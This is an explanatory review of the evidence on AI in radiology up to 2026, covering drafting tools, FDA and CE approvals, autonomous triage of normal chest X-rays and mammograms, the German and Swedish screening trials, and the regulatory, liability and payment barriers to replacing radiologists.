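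Two studies from 2026 show how much AI's effect on reporting speed can vary between radiologists. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists wrote reports with and without AI. One was 27% faster with it, another 11% faster and the third 9% slower. The 27% gain was statistically significant, but the other two differences and the overall saving of 7.8% were not. In *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation*, a neuroradiologist with 25 years of experience took 28 minutes to report 30 cases with AI and 43 minutes without it, a saving of 35%, but the study had only two readers.

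On 30 November 2026 the company Aidoc released results for First Read, its AI software for drafting radiology reports, from a study of more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays that it describes as preliminary. Reviewers who did not know which reports had used the software found discrepancies of likely clinical importance in 2.4% of CT reports written with it and 4.4% of those written without it, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). For chest X-rays the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%. If independent researchers confirm these results, AI drafting may reduce errors as well as speed up reporting.

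### Narrow tools

Davenport and Dreyer thought a full reading would need thousands of narrow tools. This is less of an obstacle now because developers no longer have to build a separate detector for every finding. Many now start from a foundation model, which they train on a large and varied dataset and then adapt to particular tasks.

In September 2026 the FDA cleared a chest X-ray detector built this way, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The same month, a2z Radiology AI announced clearance for a tool that checks CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis for ten findings, according to Imaging Technology News' *a2z Radiology AI Expands Abdomen-Pelvis CT Triage Portfolio* (2026). By November a2z had a third cleared tool for the same kind of scan, according to Imaging Technology News' *a2z Radiology Receives FDA Approval of a2z-Omni-Triage*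 (2026).

Ten findings are still very few compared with the nearly 20,000 terms in the catalogue that Langlotz cites. Drafting models are a more serious challenge to the essay because they are designed to describe everything a radiologist would mention. Northwestern's single model covers all plain X-rays, and Aidoc tested First Read on both CT and X-rays. But the amount of editing at Northwestern shows that a model able to draft a full report can still be far from producing one that a radiologist could sign unchanged.

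US hospitals also can't yet buy such a model as a cleared product. Mesko found that by September 2026 the FDA had authorized no device that uses generative AI, the kind that writes text. The FDA has given some of these devices a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but does not permit sale. First Read received one for chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026), and Harrison.ai's drafting product received one in November, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

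### Scarce labelled data

The lack of labelled images has also become less of an obstacle, because models that draft reports learn from pairs of images and reports, which hospitals already have in their archives. Northwestern trained its model on its own records, so it did not need a national repository or people to label each image by hand. The model was small by current standards, with about 211 million parameters.

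A model trained on these reports learns to write what radiologists write, including their mistakes, because the reports are not the definitive diagnoses that Davenport and Dreyer wanted. That may be good enough for a draft that a radiologist will check. Definitive diagnoses are still scarce, and the shortage now affects testing more than training, because showing that AI is better than radiologists requires knowing which patients were really ill. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial.

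### Unready clinical processes

Of the three obstacles, the difficulty of fitting AI into hospitals' workflow has the strongest support from later evidence. In Pew's survey, 40% of hospitals called this a major barrier and another 45% called it a minor one. Even in the Swiss network, which had years of experience, only one in five AI results was ready before the radiologist reported the scan. A detection that arrives after the report can't save reading time and may force the radiologist to go back to the case.

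Still, hospitals do manage to install the tools. In Becker and colleagues' survey, only 18% of AI users reported major problems with integration, although more than a third skipped the question. Cost, which the essay treated mainly as a matter for insurers, ranked first among barriers in Pew's survey, where 65% of hospitals called it a major barrier. It also ranked first among European radiology staff in 2024 and breast radiologists in 2026.

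### Time for consulting, and radiologists who avoid AI

None of these studies recorded what radiologists did with the time they saved, so they provide no evidence that it went to consulting with other physicians. In a survey by Zanardo and colleagues on how radiologists should use any time that AI saves, 40% of respondents chose talking to other clinicians and 36% chose talking to patients. Zanardo and colleagues warn that this will take a strong effort, because employers may prefer to have more scans read. It seems more likely that the time will go to reading more scans, since caseloads are rising and posts are unfilled.

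The essay's warning to radiologists who refuse to work with AI is also untested. Langlotz repeated it to Knowable Magazine in July 2026, saying that radiologists who use AI will replace those who don't. But the surveys of AI use did not cover what became of non-users, and the employment figures do not separate them from users. While employers are struggling to fill posts, they have little reason to turn away a radiologist who prefers to work without AI.

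## AI that reports scans without a radiologist

Davenport and Dreyer thought AI was unlikely to take over reading scans, and they expected regulation, liability and insurance to slow any such change. Software that reports scans without a radiologist tests both views. Since 2022, two companies have won permission to sell such software in the European Union, one for chest X-rays and one for screening mammograms. Both permissions cover only examinations that the software finds clearly normal, and laws and guidelines on who may report a scan still apply.

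### Normal chest X-rays

In March 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit announced CE marking, the permission to market a medical device in the European Union, for its software ChestLink. If ChestLink classifies a chest X-ray with high confidence as showing nothing a doctor would need to act on, it issues the report and no radiologist looks at the image. Every other X-ray goes to a radiologist. *Autonomous Radiology AI*, an analysis of the clearance by the consultancy Hardian Health, suggests "partial autonomy" as a better description than Oxipit's "fully autonomous". Fischer's *Oxipit scores CE Mark for first autonomous AI application, ChestLink* (2022) reports that Oxipit expected the software to automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting, depending on the type of hospital.

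The public evidence at the time came from the manufacturer. Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* reports that ChestLink had processed more than 500,000 X-rays under supervision, with a sensitivity of 99% and no clinically relevant errors. At that sensitivity, the software would pass 10 of every 1,000 abnormal X-rays as normal. Both claims can be true only if the abnormalities it missed were harmless. Oxipit also told hospitals to begin with an audit of old X-rays, followed by a period in which people check every AI report.

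Tuning the software to miss very few abnormal X-rays limits how much work it can remove. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which AI tuned for autonomous use exceeded 99% sensitivity but recognized only 28% to 67% of normal X-rays as normal (its specificity). Radiologists would still have to read the rest, which is between a third and almost three-quarters of the normal X-rays.

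### Clearly normal mammograms

Autonomous reporting is attractive in breast screening because radiologists are scarce and most mammograms are normal. European programs usually use double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram separately. About 97% of these mammograms are normal, according to Vara, a Berlin company that makes screening software.

Vara's software went on sale in October 2025 as an independent second reader, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara granted CE mark for AI breast imaging software*. In that role, a radiologist still reads every examination. On 2 September 2026, Vara (2026) announced CE certification for what it calls autonomous triage, which removes the radiologist from some examinations. The scoring described below is from the earlier version studied in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography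 screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), and the certified product may use a different threshold.

1. The software analyzes all the images from a woman's visit, together with her earlier mammograms if it has them, and gives the examination a score from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious).
2. It compares the score with a threshold. Eisemann and colleagues used one that older German examinations suggested would put about 60% of women in the "normal" group.
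3. The AI reports the examinations that it classifies as clearly normal. At least one radiologist reads each of the others. The certificate covers organized screening only, so women with symptoms still see a radiologist's report.
4. A monitoring system called ATMON sets the threshold for each site and tracks changes in the mammography machines, the cancer detection rate and the share of women recalled for more tests. If these move outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists.

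The fourth step addresses a known weakness, which is that one threshold may not suit every machine or site. University of St. Gallen's *New Publication in Insights into Imaging* (2026) describes a test of one commercial algorithm on 22,673 mammograms from three types of machine. A single threshold made screening noticeably worse than double reading by people. Separate thresholds for each type helped, but performance on one type stayed poor. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a similar problem. Google installed its mammography AI at 12 British sites, without letting it affect patients' care, and found that the threshold needed resetting.

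Monitoring cannot catch every kind of failure quickly. If the AI clears a woman who has cancer, the error may go unnoticed until she develops symptoms or returns for her next screening. Nash and colleagues, writing about chest X-rays, suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the examinations AI has cleared, which would reveal some of these errors sooner.

### A worked example for 10,000 women

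If 10,000 women attend a program with double reading, radiologists carry out 20,000 readings. The table illustrates what would happen if AI cleared 30% or 56.7% of the examinations. The first figure is arbitrary, and the second is the share that Vara's software tagged as normal in the study by Eisemann and colleagues.

| Share cleared by AI (illustrative) | Examinations no radiologist reads | Readings that disappear | Readings left if two radiologists read the rest | Readings left if one radiologist reads the rest |
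|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,000 | 6,000 | 14,000 | 7,000 |
| 56.7% | 5,670 | 11,340 | 8,660 | 4,330 |

The third column counts only the two readings each cleared examination would have needed. The last column shows the minimum amount of human reading that the certificate allows.

The share of reading time saved would be smaller than the share of readings removed, because normal examinations are quicker to read. In the German study, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations that the AI had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. At those speeds, removing 56.7% of the readings would save about 43% of the reading time.

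Some cancers would also be missed. Among all 461,818 women in the study, radiologists found 45 cancers in examinations that the AI had tagged as normal. That is about one per 10,000 women screened, and 1.6% of the cancers that screening found. The true number could be higher, since radiologists who saw the "normal" tag may have looked less closely. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) reports a similar tradeoff in a Norwegian analysis of past examinations, with about 70% less human reading and 2.7% of screen-detected cancers missed.

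### The two main screening studies

The German study, PRAIM, is the main published evidence behind Vara's certificate, but it tested radiologists working with AI. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists at 12 sites read the mammograms, two to each examination. They could choose a viewer that showed the AI's "normal" tag and had a "safety net", which warned them if they judged an examination normal but the AI had rated it highly suspicious. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its readers used this viewer.

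Eisemann and colleagues estimated that AI-supported reading found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. Radiologists in the AI group found 204 cancers after accepting safety-net warnings.

PRAIM was not randomized, and radiologists' habits distorted the comparison. Some used the AI viewer for examinations tagged as normal and switched to their old software for the rest, which left fewer cancers to find in the AI group. Before statistical correction, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without. More than half of the estimated gain came from ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could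 be due to chance.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the examinations tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15.0% lower. This is encouraging, but the calculation uses data from examinations that people did read. Stefan Bunk, the study's second author, is also Vara's chief technology officer.

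The Swedish MASAI trial has the stronger design. It randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading, as Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the AI sent examinations with low or intermediate risk scores to one radiologist and those with high scores to two. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

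This arrangement cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. It also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, as *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports. In the final results, cancers that screening had not detected appeared over the following two years in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse on this measure, but it did not show that AI-supported screening was better. Sensitivity was higher in the AI group, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

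Neither study tested AI reporting alone, since at least one radiologist read every examination in MASAI and two did in PRAIM. The Google study comes closer, because it scored the AI's own decisions on 115,973 past mammograms, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist, but its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%. This is a large advantage in detection over a single radiologist, but the study used stored images, so it does not show what happens to patients when a screening program acts on the AI's decisions.

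### General AI models compared with radiologists

Screening software checks one kind of image for one kind of problem, while the general models behind chatbots can attempt any scan. Radiologists still did better than these models in the newest broad comparison, from 2026. That test, RadLE 2.0 from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, gave 200 cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists. Correct diagnoses earned points, confident mistakes lost points, and "I don't know" scored zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

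Google's Gemini 3 Pro was almost as accurate as the radiologists. In the first version of the test, in September 2025, the best model got about 30% right and radiologists got 83%. The remaining difference is largely in deciding when to leave a case to someone else, which matters a great deal if no radiologist will check the answer. Developers have released newer models since, so these results may understate what AI can do now.

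Results were worse on routine X-rays. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (July 2026) tested general models on 70 practice papers in a former format of the British radiologists' examination, where about half the X-rays are normal. None of the models passed a single paper. Harrison.ai has an interest in that finding because the report presents its own competing radiology model.

Specialized AI has gone further. In September 2026 *Science* published a paper on DAMO RADAR, a system from Alibaba's research academy and a hospital in Zhejiang that looks for 146 conditions on abdominal CT. It was more accurate on average than 23 of 26 radiologists from 14 hospitals, according to 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026). At least for the abdomen, this weakens the essay's argument that a full reading would need thousands of narrow tools. But RADAR marks likely abnormalities for a doctor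 and does not write the report. Xiao Wenbo, the hospital's head of radiology, wants doctors to read each scan first and the AI to then check their reading.

### The dispute over replacement

Hinton had already moved toward Davenport and Dreyer's position. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie. He now expected AI and a radiologist together to interpret most medical images, and radiologists to become much more efficient. The same article described the Mayo Clinic, which had gone from about 260 radiologists in 2016 to more than 400 while adopting over 250 AI models, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*.

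Hospital managers have revived the claim that AI could replace radiologists. On 25 March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" immediately if the rules allowed it. Katz proposed that AI read mammograms first and radiologists check only the abnormal ones, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*. His proposal is close to what Vara's certificate permits, though Vara's software also sends radiologists the examinations it is unsure about.

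David Lubarsky, who heads another New York hospital network, told the same panel that for women not at high risk, the AI's negative results were wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. The figure sounds better than it is because few screened women have cancer. In PRAIM, screening found about 62 cancers per 10,000 women, so a machine that called every woman healthy would be wrong only about 62 times in 10,000. Three missed cancers would be about 5% of that total. The figure is also hard to interpret without a follow-up period. Even after ordinary double reading in MASAI, about 18 women per 10,000 developed a cancer that screening had not detected.

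Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that AI-only readings "would immediately result in patient harm and death". The screening studies don't support a claim that broad for clearly normal mammograms, but it is easier to defend for the whole range of scans because general models are often confidently wrong.

Jack Brunner, director of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, objected to replacing radiologists with AI on both economic and technical grounds. Radiology labor takes less than 1% of the department's $9.2 billion budget, so replacing every radiologist would save at most about $92 million a year, while the department expects a $1.2 billion deficit within four years. Brunner also cited missing infrastructure and "hallucinations", findings that AI invents, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. The objection about hallucinations applies to models that write reports.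 Software that only scores mammograms can raise false alarms, but it can't describe a tumor in another organ.

### Rules, liability and payment

In April 2018, within weeks of the essay's publication, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which checks retinal images for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting them, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. In radiology, however, Seth writes in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* that regulators have approved current AI only to support doctors' decisions. Katz's proposal would also need a change in New York's state rules.

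Payment is another barrier. Even if New York changed its rules, a hospital that let AI report scans alone would lose Medicare and Medicaid payments for those scans, because both programs require a physician's final reading. Private insurers set their own terms, but a hospital would find it hard to run one reading system for privately insured patients and another for publicly insured ones.

The essay asked who is responsible for a missed cancer, and that question remains open. Seth, a radiologist who works for the AI company Rad AI, notes that vendors explicitly disclaim responsibility for diagnosis. If a hospital used their tools without a radiologist, the hospital, the clinician and the vendor could each dispute the blame. Nash and colleagues describe the same gap in Britain, where instructions for commercial tools typically make the health professional responsible for every decision, which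 makes little sense when no professional has seen the image.

In Europe, AI that reports scans on its own can be approved for sale while other rules still restrict its use. British radiation rules require a human to sign off each report, so Nash and colleagues conclude that autonomous reporting is illegal in Britain. Hardian Health interprets the European Union's radiation directive as also making a trained person responsible for evaluating an X-ray. Germany's binding screening guideline calls for two radiologists. Vara itself does not expect screening programs to adopt autonomous triage immediately. The European Union's AI Act will also require human oversight of medical devices, but not until August 2028.

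AI doesn't have to be substantially better than radiologists to be sold in Europe for reporting scans on its own, so the essay was too pessimistic when it suggested that this might be required first. CE marking requires a device to be safe and to perform as its maker intends, and ChestLink obtained it before anyone had published a peer-reviewed study of its performance. Vara had better evidence from the PRAIM study, but the study's main test was whether cancer detection was at most 10% lower with AI than without it, and it never measured autonomous reporting directly.

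The essay's caution about the rules on use and payment has held up better. British law and the main US public insurance programs still require human involvement, even though AI has outperformed individual radiologists in some tests. That fits the essay's expectation, but it does not show that better accuracy would be enough to change the rules. Patients may also object. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5% supported autonomous AI. Practice has changed on more modest evidence where a radiologist stays involved. Many Swedish regions have begun to adopt AI-supported screening, according to Lund University.
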